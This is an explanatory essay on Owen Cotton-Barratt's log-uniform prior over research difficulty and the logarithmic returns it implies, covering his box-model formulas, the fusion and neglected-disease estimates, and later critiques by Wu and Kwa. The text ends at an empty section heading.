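# Cotton-Barratt's log-uniform prior over research difficulty and the logarithmic returns it implies

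## How a log-uniform prior over difficulty gives logarithmic returns

In 2014 and 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt, working in Oxford for the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Project, wrote a series of essays on how to choose between research problems without knowing how much work each will take. He wrote for governments deciding how much to spend on fields such as fusion or medicine, and for individual donors weighing research against direct aid. The essays use a log-uniform prior over difficulty, which is a belief, held before the work starts, that gives equal probability to equal ratios of difficulty. For example, a problem is as likely to need between 1 and 10 units of resources as between 10 and 100. The prior is flat when plotted against the logarithm of the resources needed. It follows that every doubling of the total resources put into a problem adds the same chance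 of solving it, which is what Cotton-Barratt means by logarithmic returns.

Cotton-Barratt derives the logarithmic returns in the first essay, *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, which covers the same material as a talk he gave at the Good Done Right conference in Oxford in July 2014.

### Difficulty as a threshold

Owen Cotton-Barratt starts from a deliberately crude model. Each problem has a difficulty, D, which is the total amount of resources needed to solve it, measured in dollars or researcher-hours. Spending achieves nothing until it reaches D, when the problem is completely solved. After the work is done (ex post), a graph of success against spending is therefore a single step. Before the work is done (ex ante), nobody knows where the step lies, so the probability of success rises gradually with spending.

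The log-uniform prior suits one-off problems, which need solving only once and have no obvious set of comparable cases. Cotton-Barratt's examples include building an economically efficient fusion reactor and proving or disproving the Goldbach conjecture, which claims that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. He thinks political lobbying might belong here too. By contrast, giving a laptop to every child is a vast job, but a planner can estimate its cost fairly well because it repeats a known task many times. Some intellectual work can be estimated in the same way. Nobody can say exactly how long one page will take to proofread, but the estimate for a 100,000-word book is quite good because the slow and quick pages average out.

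Splitting a research question into parts does not usually turn it into a job of the laptop kind. One part may hold nearly all the difficulty, in which case progress on the others is little guide to how much is left. In September 2026 the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026) that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had proved a weaker relative of Goldbach's conjecture, in which the two numbers need only have an odd number of prime factors, rather than be prime. The best earlier result, from 2024, covered only sufficiently large even numbers and depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. The new proof is real progress in number theory, but on the threshold picture it counts for nothing towards Goldbach itself. It also gives no good estimate of how much work remains, because the difficulty may lie in requiring the numbers to be prime.

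### From ignorance of scale to a flat curve

Someone who knows nothing about a problem has no reason to expect its difficulty D to be near a thousand hours rather than near a million, and the shape of their belief should not change if they count in years instead. Cotton-Barratt calls for a scale-free prior in this situation, which means a power law, with the probability density at D proportional to D raised to some fixed negative power. If people have already spent cumulative resources z on the problem and failed, that rules out all values of D below z, and the remaining probability scales up to total 1. The result is a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that D exceeds any larger value d is (z/d)^α. A small shape parameter α leaves a lot of probability on difficulties far beyond z.

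The argument does not determine α. The log-uniform prior is the power law with density proportional to 1/D, and the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2023) notes in *The Lindy Effect* that this is not a proper probability distribution. Excluding difficulties below z does not help, because the density above z still integrates to infinity. Ord describes a fix that the astrophysicist Richard Gott proposed for a related question, how long something will last given its present age. The longer something lasts in total, the more moments there are at which we might encounter it, and the less likely we are to encounter it at exactly its present age. Gott therefore multiplies the density by another 1/t, where t is the total lifespan, and gets a Pareto distribution with α = 1. Applying this to research would require assuming that we are observing the project at a random point in its total effort. Cotton-Barratt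 does not assume this, but leaves α open and suggests estimating it from a very broad class of problems that people have already solved.

He took the Pareto model from earlier work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual tasks. In *Predicting AGI*, Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) gave three arguments for it: dimensional analysis, which is close to the argument from scale above; a link to stable distributions; and Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that an unbroken run will end. They used it to model the "time to taxi", their term for the wait until researchers have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI needs, rather than the wait for AGI itself. A Pareto distribution is densest at the shortest waits, so they concluded that short-term strategies deserved much more emphasis than a less skewed distribution with the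 same median would suggest, according to *New Paper* (2013), the announcement of the work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

Cotton-Barratt does not think people's real beliefs about difficulty are exactly log-uniform. People usually have some evidence, such as a rough comparison with other problems or a sense of how fast the work is going, but they cannot write down the distribution it implies. He therefore asks what general shape that distribution would have, given that they don't know the order of magnitude of the difficulty. His test for that ignorance is that no tenfold range of difficulty, from X to 10X, should hold more than 30% of the probability, though the 30% is adjustable. A distribution that meets this condition cannot be tightly bunched on a logarithmic scale. It will probably also be smooth, because many small uncertainties blur it, and it will have a single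 peak unless the person has several distinct ideas of how the solution might come.

A smooth, wide curve is nearly flat over any short stretch. For example, a bell curve on the logarithmic scale needs a standard deviation of about 1.3 orders of magnitude to barely pass the 30% test. Its height then stays within a factor of two of the peak across a range of difficulties a little over a thousandfold wide. Cotton-Barratt similarly claims that, for the curve he draws, the flat approximation is never wrong by much more than a factor of two over the central range. The approximation is poor in the tails, where the bell curve slopes steeply.

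The prior can only be log-uniform over a limited range, though, because there are infinitely many orders of magnitude above any given difficulty. Giving each the same probability would make the total infinite if that probability were positive and zero otherwise, but a probability distribution must total one.

### The box model and its formulas

Cotton-Barratt bounds the log-uniform prior at both ends. Let x be the problem's lowest plausible difficulty and y the highest. Between x and y, the prior density is constant on a logarithmic scale, so its graph is a rectangle, which gives the box model its name. With natural logarithms, the box has width ln(y) − ln(x), or ln(y/x). Its area must be 1, so its height is 1/ln(y/x).

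The chance of having solved the problem by the time spending reaches z is the share of the box to the left of z:

chance of success by z = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

Going from z to 2z raises the numerator by ln 2 whatever z was, so each doubling adds ln 2 / ln(y/x) to the chance of success. The derivative of the same expression gives the chance that one extra unit of resources makes the difference:

marginal chance at z, ex ante = 1 / (z ln(y/x))

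That figure belongs to someone planning the whole project in advance. A person who has watched z go by without a solution knows that D is larger than z, and must divide by the probability of having got this far without success, which is ln(y/z)/ln(y/x). The width of the original box cancels:

marginal chance at z, after failure = 1 / (z ln(y/z))

The lower limit x has vanished from this last formula. Once the work has passed x, it no longer matters where the box began.

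Suppose difficulty is log-uniform between 1 unit and 1,000,000. The range has a logarithmic width of ln(1,000,000), about 13.8, and contains very nearly twenty doublings. Each doubling adds about 5 percentage points to the ex ante chance of success, so going from 1 unit to 2 adds as much as going from 400,000 to 800,000. Each tenfold range holds a sixth of the probability, about 17%, so the chance of success by 1,000 units is one half, and the prior comfortably passes the ignorance test.

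Now suppose that people have spent those 1,000 units without finding a solution. Doubling the total to 2,000 has about a 10% chance of solving the problem. This chance is higher than before because failure has ruled out ten of the twenty doublings, and the remaining ten, still equally likely, now share all the probability. The problem itself is no easier. But the median estimate of D has risen from 1,000 to about 32,000, and the next doubling takes 1,000 units instead of the single unit needed for the first. The chance of success per unit spent has fallen from about 7% at the outset to about 0.014%.

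Each of the three remaining orders of magnitude now has a one-third probability, so this belief would fail the 30% test it passed at the start. Cotton-Barratt intends the test to apply to what people would have believed before anyone began work.

For a Pareto distribution the corresponding result is shorter:

marginal chance at z, after failure = α / z

Both expressions fall roughly as 1/z, and both have a second factor that reflects how hard the problem is likely to be. They are equal at a given z if α = 1/ln(y/z), which is about 0.145 at 1,000 units in the example. With α fixed at that value, they diverge as z increases further.

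| Spent so far without success | Chance that the next doubling succeeds: box from 1 to 1,000,000 | The same chance: Pareto, α = 0.145 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 30% | 9.5% |
| 500,000 | 100% | 9.5% |

The Pareto column stays constant because the distribution has no upper end. Ruling out the lower difficulties and rescaling the rest gives the same curve starting further along, so the next doubling always has a 1 − 2^(−α) chance of success. The log-uniform prior has an upper limit, y, so each failure narrows the remaining range and raises the chance that the next doubling will succeed. At half of y, the prior implies that the next doubling is certain to succeed, but nobody should take that certainty seriously. A person who had spent 500,000 units on a problem without result would start to doubt a ceiling of 1,000,000 long before feeling sure of success. The log-uniform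 prior is therefore best suited to the middle of its range.

The log-uniform prior is practical because people can estimate its inputs. Cotton-Barratt thinks it is easier to name a highest plausible difficulty, y, by introspection than to name a shape parameter, α, and errors in y have surprisingly little effect. If the right value of y in the example were a billion instead of a million, the chance of success in the next doubling after 1,000 units would be 5% instead of 10%, so a thousandfold error in y changes the answer by only a factor of two. Intuition is a much worse guide to α. The value in Gott's argument, α = 1, puts 90% of the probability within the next tenfold increase in effort, even though it seems modest. Someone who didn't know the order of magnitude would be much less confident than that.

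### Where the premises give way

Cotton-Barratt names several situations in which someone can be very unsure of D without expecting logarithmic returns. One is when D has a known minimum. Suppose a project has a routine part that will certainly take 1,000 units and a part of radically unknown difficulty, for which the prior is log-uniform from 1 to 1,000,000 units. The unknown part has a 50% chance of needing no more than 1,000 units, so the total has a 50% chance of falling between 1,000 and 2,000. Doubling from 2,000 to 4,000 units adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success, the next doubling adds 6, and later doublings approach the usual 5. Returns are therefore roughly logarithmic well above the minimum, but not near it.

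A known slow method has the opposite effect. Suppose a tedious procedure is sure to work at a cost of 100,000 units, and the open question is whether a quicker one exists. Then D cannot exceed 100,000. With the same box for the quicker route, each doubling adds 5 percentage points until the last one, from 50,000 to 100,000. That doubling adds about 22, because the sixth of the probability that lay above 100,000 is now at exactly 100,000.

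Both the Pareto distribution and the box assume that a problem can be solved with some finite amount of effort, though Cotton-Barratt acknowledges for the Pareto case that some problems will turn out to be impossible. Before work begins, the correction is to multiply the chance of success by the probability that the problem is solvable. If that probability is 80%, each doubling in the example adds 4 percentage points instead of 5. Once work has begun, failure narrows the box but also makes it less likely that a solution exists. After 1,000 units without success, the probability that the problem is solvable has dropped from 80% to 67%, and the next doubling has a 6.7% chance of success, compared with 10% under the plain box. After 500,000 units, the next doubling is certain to succeed under the plain box, but has only a 17% chance once impossibility is allowed for. This is probably the most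 important amendment to the model for problems that have already absorbed a great deal of effort.

People can also often see that success is not close. Cotton-Barratt's example is that an extra $100 will not produce fusion power today, although the formula gives it some small chance. An observer who can see this can move the left edge of the box beyond z. If it is clear at 1,000 units that nothing will happen before 2,000, the next doubling has no chance of success and the one after it has about an 11% chance. The same problem later arose in forecasting AGI. Tom Davidson's report for the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, builds a prior mainly from the failure to develop AGI by the end of 2020 and the effort spent on trying. Davidson notes that one can extend it to include the belief that AGI is visibly at least six years away. Cotton-Barratt does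 not consider the problem serious for funding decisions, because they depend on the difference extra resources make over the whole course of the work, and the stretch just ahead has little effect on that.

The threshold leaves out luck, though two equally skilled teams might need very different amounts of effort to make the same discovery. Cotton-Barratt expected that allowing for luck would not change the results much, and this holds up reasonably well. Suppose that each unit of effort has the same small chance, k, of success, and that nobody knows k. If belief about k is uniform on a logarithmic scale, then belief about the total effort needed is also uniform on that scale, except for a blur of about half an order of magnitude. If the range is wide, the blur softens its ends and leaves the middle unchanged. Ord, who writes about lifespans, works through a different case, in which k is equally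 likely to take any value between zero and some maximum. The result is again a power law in the long run, with α = 1, but Ord notes that this requires k to be able to come arbitrarily close to zero. Diminishing returns therefore depend on the possibility that the problem is enormously hard. If k certainly exceeds some floor, however low, the tail eventually becomes exponential, and each further unit of effort then has about the same chance of success as the one before.

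A more basic objection is that the box model treats every unsuccessful unit as evidence that D is larger than people hoped. The economist Nicholas Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, points out that failure may equally mean that the solver chose a bad approach. In Wu's model, a solver can think up a new approach at a cost, and must divide a limited flow of effort among the available approaches. Each approach is either flawed, in which case it never works, or sound, in which case it succeeds at random, quickly if the problem is easy and slowly if it is hard. The solver does not know which it is.

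When the difficulty is known, the best policy is to give each approach a fixed amount of effort and never return to it, but when the difficulty is uncertain, returning can be better. Wu computes a case in which three approaches in four are sound, the problem is equally likely to be hard or easy, and sound approaches work twice as fast on an easy problem. The solver should work on the first approach until time 1.06, on the second until 2.12, and then on both together until 2.25 before starting a third. By Wu's formulas, failure on the second approach raises the probability that the problem is hard from 60% to 69%. It also raises the probability that the first approach is sound from 41% to 43%, because the first failure is weaker evidence against that approach if the problem is hard.

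The probability that a problem is hard therefore depends on how people have divided their effort. In the same example, it is 57% after 2.12 units without success on a single approach, but 69% if the solver divides those units equally between two. If the solver keeps working on the same approaches for long enough, the probability returns towards the original 50%, because it becomes almost certain that all of them are flawed, and effort on a flawed approach reveals nothing about difficulty. A new approach is then almost as promising as the first one was at the start. Wu also finds that a solver who thinks a hard problem only takes longer to solve never stops looking for new approaches, whereas one who thinks that "hard" might mean impossible stops after a finite number.

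Wu's model has only two levels of difficulty, so it does not represent someone who is ignorant across six orders of magnitude or overturn the logarithmic rule for that person. It does show that z is an incomplete record, because z omits how many methods researchers have tried. If a thousand researchers have all tried the same method on one problem and have tried fifty methods on another, Cotton-Barratt's formula gives both problems the same marginal chance, but a funder with a new method has good reason to prefer the first.

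## From the chance of success to the value of an extra dollar

To value a chance of solving a problem, we need to know how much difference the solution would make. For most research, somebody would eventually find the solution anyway, so Cotton-Barratt (2014), in *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, compares a solution now with the same solution later. Most of the value of research is then speed-up value, the benefit of having a solution earlier than otherwise. If a donor's money produces a malaria vaccine one year sooner, for example, the donor has bought one extra year of protection from malaria.

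This comparison suits solutions that produce benefits every year. It doesn't suit an attempt to break a cipher to read a single message, with a method nobody expects to use again. It also fails when a solution is worth something only if it arrives before a given date.

### A single funder

The simplest case is a funder who pays for all the work on a problem, as a government might. The funder can spend an extra dollar on research today, or invest it for a year and spend it on the same research then. Total research by the end of next year is the same either way, so nothing after that point affects the choice. Spending now gives an extra chance of having the solution a year earlier. In the box model that chance is k/z, where z is cumulative resources and k is a constant that depends on how hard the problem is likely to be. If B is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, then:

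value of spending the dollar now = kB/z

Waiting earns interest at a rate i. The funder should therefore keep adding money until kB/z has fallen to i, which happens when:

optimal cumulative spending: z = kB/i

Cotton-Barratt assumes an interest rate of 3% and k = 1/15, which gives a roughly even chance of success before cumulative spending reaches a thousand times its present level. Cumulative spending should then be about twice the yearly benefit of a solution. For a more hopeful problem, with a two-thirds chance of success within a hundredfold increase, he says it should be about four times the yearly benefit, though the formula gives nearly five.

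If B grows at the interest rate, as it might for a discovery that makes the whole economy more productive, the optimal total z grows at that rate too. To keep up, the funder must add iz each year, which equals kB and so doesn't depend on the interest rate. With k = 1/15, the funder should spend a fifteenth of the yearly benefit every year until someone finds the solution.

This assumes that the funder can move research freely from one year to the next, which is easier with money than with researchers. It also assumes that the value of doing the research at different times has a single peak, so a funder who prefers today to next year does not need to check every later year.

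### When other people are paying too

Most donors add to work that others already fund. Cotton-Barratt assumes that the others will not change their plans in response. An extra dollar then puts the whole effort one dollar ahead of schedule until the solution arrives. If that would have happened in year n, when the field is spending R(n) a year, the dollar brings it forward by 1/R(n) of a year. Weighting each year by its chance of containing the solution, p(n), gives:

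expected speed-up value = the sum over all years of p(n) × B / R(n)

To get a usable formula from this, he assumes that annual resources have grown at a constant rate f and will continue to. Cumulative resources then grow at the same rate. Equal ratios of difficulty are equally likely under the log-uniform prior, so every year has the same chance of success until the total reaches y. It takes about ln(y/z)/f years to get there. If p is the chance of success by then, each year's share is about pf/ln(y/z). Meanwhile the speed-up that the dollar buys shrinks by a factor of 1 + f each year, and the sum of those shrinking terms is about 1/f. The growth rate cancels:

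value of an extra dollar ≈ pB / (R ln(y/z))

Here R is annual resources today. The full sum is lower by a fraction z/y, which is 1% when y is a hundred times z. The level y can now be any total for which the estimator is willing to give a chance of success, rather than only the highest plausible difficulty.

The formula depends on several assumptions, and it is worth seeing what happens when they fail:

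- **Other funding does not respond.** A donor's money might attract other funders by showing that a field is worthwhile, or drive them away by using up the best opportunities. Cotton-Barratt chose the middle position for lack of data.
- **Funding grows exponentially.** This usually holds roughly, because the economy grows exponentially and a problem's share of it tends to change gradually.
- **The solution comes all at once.** This is the threshold picture again.
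- **The yearly benefit is constant in present terms.** A year of the solution a century from now must be worth as much, after discounting, as a year of it today. If the benefit is instead a fixed sum each year, and both the discount rate and the growth of funding are 3%, the value of the extra dollar falls by about half.

A second, smaller benefit is that once someone solves the problem, the last dollar of planned spending becomes free for something else. Cotton-Barratt multiplies that dollar by a factor V, because whoever holds it may use it less well than the original donor would have. He suggests V = 0.8 for a malaria vaccine. He thinks the freed money will rarely change the answer by more than a factor of two for problems worth funding, and for large, distant benefits it hardly matters.

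The single-funder result divides by cumulative resources z, while the result with other funders divides by annual resources R. If a field grows steadily at rate f, z is about R/f, so a field growing at 5% a year has cumulative resources of about twenty times its annual spending. Fields growing at the same steady rate therefore rank the same by z as by R.

Without steady growth, the two can give completely different answers. For example, a field might have absorbed $100 billion in the past and now get only $100 million a year, with k = 0.1 and a solution worth $10 billion a year. For a single funder, kB/z is 1%, well below the 3% available from waiting. The formula with R, however, gives $10 of benefit per dollar. Both figures can describe the same steadily growing field only if it grows by 0.1% a year, and at that rate cumulative spending would take nearly 700 years to double. The $10 comes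 from counting benefits centuries away at full value. For a field that has boomed or collapsed, it's safer to return to the sum and use a realistic forecast of spending.

### The fusion estimate

Cotton-Barratt's worked example is nuclear fusion. He assumes annual resources of $5 billion, a yearly benefit of $1,000 billion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the total is a hundred times what it is today. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the expected benefit is:

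(0.5 × $1,000 billion) / ($5 billion × 4.6) ≈ $22 for every dollar spent

He concludes that the world may be investing far too little in fusion, and that a more careful calculation with better figures might be justified. Under the single-funder result, the right annual spending is kB, or about $109 billion on these figures, which is 22 times the assumed $5 billion.

Of these inputs, people know least about how much more work fusion needs, and that input has the weakest effect. The table holds the chance of success at 50% and changes only the total at which that chance applies.

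| Total spending at which success has a 50% chance, as a multiple of today's total | Expected benefit per extra dollar |
|---|---|
| 10 | $43 |
| 100 | $22 |
| 1,000 | $14 |
| 10,000 | $11 |
| 1,000,000 | $7 |

A hundred-thousandfold disagreement about difficulty changes the estimate by only a factor of six. The estimate is more sensitive to the other inputs. If fusion were worth $100 billion a year instead of $1,000 billion, the estimate would fall from $22 to $2.20.

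The estimate also depends heavily on the chance of early success. An extra dollar brings an early solution forward by much more time than a late one, because annual spending keeps growing. About half of the $22 comes from the 7.5% chance that fusion succeeds before cumulative spending next doubles. If an expert could rule that out, and spread the same 50% chance over the remaining range, the estimate would fall to about $12.50. Ruling out success until cumulative spending had grown tenfold would reduce it to about $4. Cotton-Barratt expects his assumptions to put the estimate off by no more than a factor of two or three in most cases. That seems fair for the first correction but not for the second.

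### Dalton's study of neglected diseases

Max Dalton, a research intern working with Cotton-Barratt at the Global Priorities Project, was the first to apply the model in detail. He estimated the value of funding research into diseases of the developing world in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), where one DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death. In his model, extra funding leads to the earlier discovery of a vaccine or other means of control, so the disease is eradicated, or nearly eradicated, sooner. The benefit is the illness that people avoid between that earlier date and the date when this would otherwise have happened.

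He estimated the yearly benefit using the 2010 Global Burden of Disease study. Several of the World Health Organization's figures lay outside that study's 95% confidence intervals, so he treated the intervals as 90% intervals. He took current spending from G-FINDER, an annual survey of research funding for neglected diseases, and adjusted it slightly upward for funders the survey had missed. He forecast funding growth by averaging each disease's recent funding trend with the trends for neglected diseases generally and for American medical research.

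Other inputs needed more guesswork. Dalton assumed that 1% more funding produces only 0.35% more research, since money can't quickly create more scientists. He also assumed that published estimates of vaccine development costs were a third too low. Those estimates come largely from vaccines that succeeded, which were probably easier than average, and may leave out the basic research behind them.

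For research on neglected diseases as a whole, the median estimate was 13.9 DALYs per $1,000, compared with about 20 for the charities then recommended by Giving What We Can, an organisation that promotes effective donations. The rough 95% interval ran from 1.43 to 130. It includes the charities' figure, and its upper end is about ninety times its lower end, so the estimate doesn't show whether research or treatment was the better use of money.

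The differences between diseases were much larger. The estimate was 121 DALYs per $1,000 for research into diarrhoeal diseases, 74 for salmonella infections, and between 49 and 63 for the parasitic worm infections ascariasis, hookworm and trichuriasis. For leprosy it was 0.058, about two thousand times lower than for diarrhoeal diseases. Dalton attributes the spread mainly to how much illness each disease causes. Diarrhoeal diseases cause the loss of 89 million DALYs a year, and leprosy 5,500.

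His figures for spending support this. Diarrhoeal diseases cause about 700 DALYs a year for every $1,000 of annual research spending, and salmonella about 440. In both cases the median benefit is about 17% of that ratio. Nearly all the difference in median benefit between the two therefore comes from the burden of illness and current funding, and almost none from the estimated difficulty of the research.

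The weakest part of the study is probably the step from research to eradication. Cheap treatments already exist for some of these diseases. Dalton gives a hypothetical case in which existing drugs effectively eradicate schistosomiasis, another parasitic disease, ten years before a vaccine is ready. Bringing the vaccine forward by two years would then achieve almost nothing, but in his model it would save two years of the whole global burden. However, the headline figures also leave out the money that eradication would free for other uses, and he thought including it might double the value of some research. He took the results as a reason to study particular diseases in more detail, not to immediately change where donors give.

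### The match with scale, neglectedness and tractability

The charity evaluator GiveWell and the careers organisation 80,000 Hours were already choosing causes by an informal three-factor model. The factors are scale, neglectedness and tractability, and their product is the value of an extra dollar:

- scale = benefit per share of the problem solved
- neglectedness = proportional increase in resources per extra dollar
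- tractability = share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources

Cotton-Barratt had not set out to reproduce this model, but his formula has the same structure. B is the scale of the problem. Neglectedness is the proportion by which an extra dollar increases resources, which is 1/z, or 1/R when measured against a year's spending. The remaining factor, k, is tractability. He thought this last correspondence was the most useful, because it had never been clear how to put a number on tractability.

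He then splits k into the chance of eventual success, p; the factor 1/ln(y/z), which reflects how long success may take; and a correction, θ, for cases where the box model is wrong about the present. A perpetual motion machine has almost no tractability because p is close to zero. Sending people to other stars may well be possible, but θ is close to zero because nobody could do it soon. If a problem is plausibly soluble and might turn out to be easy, the logarithm is the only remaining factor, and it rarely changes the answer by more than a factor of ten or so.

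### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa (2022), in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, turned this remark into a general argument. He begins with two imaginary people comparing causes. Amy thinks that cause A is 300 times larger in scale than cause B. Bernard agrees, but suggests that A might be 100 times less tractable, which would cancel most of the advantage. Kwa finds the difference in scale quite ordinary and Bernard's reply very strong. His argument runs as follows:

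1. Tractability is the expected share of a problem that a doubling of resources would solve. Under logarithmic returns, that share stays about the same from one doubling to the next.
2. Take 10% per doubling as a baseline.
3. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to reach an expected 10%. Most problems that are soluble in theory are easier than that.
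4. A problem ten times more tractable would be almost certain to yield to a single doubling. Such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected.
5. Most problems under consideration therefore lie between 1% and 100% per doubling, which is a hundredfold range.

The upper limit holds because no doubling of resources can solve more than the whole problem. The lower limit is a judgement, which Kwa supports with examples such as starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, where he thought a thousandfold increase in resources would give much better than a 10% chance of success.

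Under Cotton-Barratt's formula, if a problem has an even chance of success by the time spending reaches y, then y must be about 10^15 times the present total before a doubling of spending adds as little as 1%, the lower limit. If the chance of success p is low, a much smaller y is enough to reach that limit. When p is 6.6% for a hundredfold increase in spending, a doubling already adds only 1%. The hundredfold range is therefore reasonable for problems that people expect to solve eventually, but unsafe for those that may be impossible.

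Kwa allows for this by excluding problems that may have no solution and problems that nobody knows how to approach, such as teleportation. He also excludes work whose returns are far from logarithmic, such as paying people to haul away a pile of rubbish, where each dollar removes about as much as the last.

One commenter asked whether Kwa was assuming his conclusion by assuming logarithmic returns. Kwa replied that he was assuming a problem's tractability changes little as it becomes less neglected, which implies the conclusion but isn't identical to it. The implication is weaker than he suggests, because logarithmic returns keep tractability steady only within a single problem. Two problems can both have logarithmic returns and still differ a millionfold in how much each doubling achieves. Only the judgement about the lower limit rules that out. Kwa bases the logarithmic assumption on Cotton-Barratt's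 work and on the record of how long mathematical conjectures take to prove.

In another exchange, commenters tested the lower limit with the example of a high-school student who has spent 100 hours on a maths problem without solving it. One thought the chance of solving it in the next 100 hours was probably above 1%, since the student might find a trick. Another thought that less than 1% was reasonable if the student had tried every available method and could not learn new ones. They could not settle which student a real research field resembles. A field can usually find new methods, which supports Kwa's view, but the time spent without success is still evidence that the problem is hard.

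Other objections concern where one problem ends and another begins. A commenter imagined a researcher who solves AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, after twenty years of work. The researcher's work today is work both on alignment as a whole and on the part that will be finished by tomorrow. Its value per dollar is the same either way, but the whole problem is vastly larger in scale than tomorrow's part, so it must be vastly less tractable. Kwa answered that anyone who knows the work will take twenty years has strong evidence about its difficulty and should no longer use a logarithmic prior. This is a fair reply about the prior, but the hundredfold range still depends on comparing problems of similar size.

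Another commenter suggested that people tend to define problems so that they are mostly unsolved. For example, fewer than 10% of people are undernourished, but nobody describes global undernourishment as more than 90% solved. Changing a problem's definition raises one factor and lowers another, but the value of an extra dollar stays the same as long as all three factors use the same definition. Differences in tractability alone may therefore come more from how the problems are defined than from the problems themselves.

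The logarithmic model is least reliable where almost nobody has spent anything. As R approaches zero, the value per dollar given by the formula rises without limit. One commenter studied adaptation to extreme heat for a competition on new causes to fund and found no organisations working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money. They argued that extreme neglect often indicates a hidden barrier, such as rules on foreign funding that stop a donor from paying for a good plan to reduce air pollution in China.

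The COVID-19 vaccine shows the problem in a case with a clear goal. When the disease emerged, nobody had yet spent money on finding and distributing a vaccine for it. One commenter pointed out that going from $1 million to $2 million would obviously not appreciably raise the chance of success, because neither sum could pay to distribute a vaccine to billions of people. Going from $100 billion to $200 billion would make a real difference. The minimum cost was known to be high, so nobody should have expected logarithmic returns below it. Early work can sometimes still produce roughly logarithmic returns by encouraging later spending, but in this case far more than $2 million was obviously coming regardless.

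## Whether whole fields of research show logarithmic returns

On a single problem, returns are logarithmic only in expectation, since the actual benefit comes in one step when the problem is solved. Cotton-Barratt makes a stronger claim about whole fields. Under his "law of logarithmic returns", the actual benefits from an area with many disparate problems tend to rise with the logarithm of the resources invested, at least over a reasonable range. He mainly means research fields, but he also includes lobbying for a set of related policies and successive innovations in an industry. Because the claim is about actual rather than expected returns, historical data can contradict it.

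Cotton-Barratt presents the law of logarithmic returns as a first approximation in *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research* (2014), his guide to the series. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher had proposed a law of logarithmic returns for science in 1978, and in *Epistemetrics* he named it after the historian Edward Gibbon.

### Many steps in place of one

Suppose a field has ten problems with difficulties between 1 and 10, ten between 10 and 100, ten between 100 and 1,000, and so on, all equally valuable. If researchers solve the easiest first, each group of ten takes about ten times as much effort as the group before it and brings the same benefit. Every tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds the same benefit, and each doubling adds a smaller but roughly constant benefit. The returns curve is smooth even if everyone knows how hard each problem is, because the field has many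 problems that each add a small benefit.

The example relies on Cotton-Barratt's three assumptions, which are that difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that benefits are unrelated to difficulty, and that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best. If one discovery dominates, the field's returns jump when it is made, and he recommends going back to the model for a single problem.

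The second assumption is probably the weakest. If a problem ten times as hard is typically twice as valuable, each tenfold increase in spending brings twice the benefit of the last, and returns follow a power law. If it is typically half as valuable, each tenfold increase brings half the benefit of the last, and the total benefit approaches a ceiling. Cotton-Barratt accepts that the simplest breakthroughs sometimes have the biggest benefits.

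### The order in which people work

Returns also depend on which problems people attack first. Cotton-Barratt considers three rules:

- Best ratio first: researchers take problems in order of benefit per unit of difficulty, which requires them to know both.
- Easiest first: they know how hard each problem is, but not what a solution would be worth.
- All in parallel: they know neither, and give every unsolved problem equal resources.

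Real researchers have partial knowledge, so Cotton-Barratt expects their results to fall between those of the first rule and the last. For people who know the benefits but not the difficulties, he conjectures that the best rule is to work on every problem at once, dividing effort in proportion to the benefits.

He tested the parallel rule in a spreadsheet. His imaginary field has 100 equally valuable problems. The first has a difficulty of 1 and each later problem is 1.05 times as hard as the one before it, so the hardest has a difficulty of about 125. He gives the total difficulty as 2,484, which is the sum of only the first 99 problems. The correct total is about 2,610, but the error does not affect his comparisons.

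Under exactly logarithmic returns, the marginal return after 1,000 units of spending would be a fifth of what it was after 200, and it would halve between 1,000 and 2,000 units. Under the parallel rule with 100 problems, the marginal return after 1,000 units is about a quarter of what it was after 200, and it falls by a factor of only about 1.4 between 1,000 and 2,000. With 200 problems, it falls by a factor of 1.9 over that same doubling, close to the factor of 2 under logarithmic returns.

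The table applies the 100-problem set-up to a series of doublings. Because all the problems are equally valuable, taking the easiest first is the same as taking those with the best ratio of value to difficulty first.

| Total spent | Problems solved, easiest first | Problems solved, all in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | 1 |
| 200 | 49 | 16 |
| 400 | 62 | 33 |
| 800 | 76 | 51 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 73 |

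If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each doubling of effort solves 13 or 14 more, almost exactly matching the logarithmic law. If they work on the problems in parallel, the gain per doubling grows from 15 to 22, because the effort goes to fewer and fewer remaining problems. Cotton-Barratt doubts that the pool of problems shrinks like this much in practice. It might do so in a project with a fixed end, such as the classification of finite simple groups in mathematics, but work in most fields seems to open more questions than it closes.

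Neither rule gives logarithmic returns at the start. The first 14 problems need between 1 and 1.9 units each, so someone taking the easiest first gets almost proportional returns on the first 20 units. Someone working on all the problems in parallel solves nothing until every problem has received one unit.

The forum post *pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* gives a more exact condition for the best-ratio rule. If the amount of money people could spend at each level of cost-effectiveness, q, is proportional to 1/q², then halving the lowest acceptable q doubles the total they can spend. The value of the last dollar is then inversely proportional to total spending, so total benefit grows logarithmically. Other exponents give different curves. With 1/q³, for instance, total benefit rises with the square root of spending.

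In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt first took this to be a different assumption from his own, but agreed after the post's author pointed out that the field of 100 problems has exactly the 1/q² pattern. He was still drawn to logarithmic returns for the underlying difficulty of finding important breakthroughs. He was less sure that they hold for a funder, because a funder who advertises money for research may find many mediocre projects to spend it on, and returns would then diminish more slowly.

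According to the post, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default and cites Cotton-Barratt's model to support this. For GiveWell's opportunities, however, it used a curve on which doubling the spending reduces the value of the last dollar by about 23%, compared with 50% under logarithmic returns.

### The price of a healthy year

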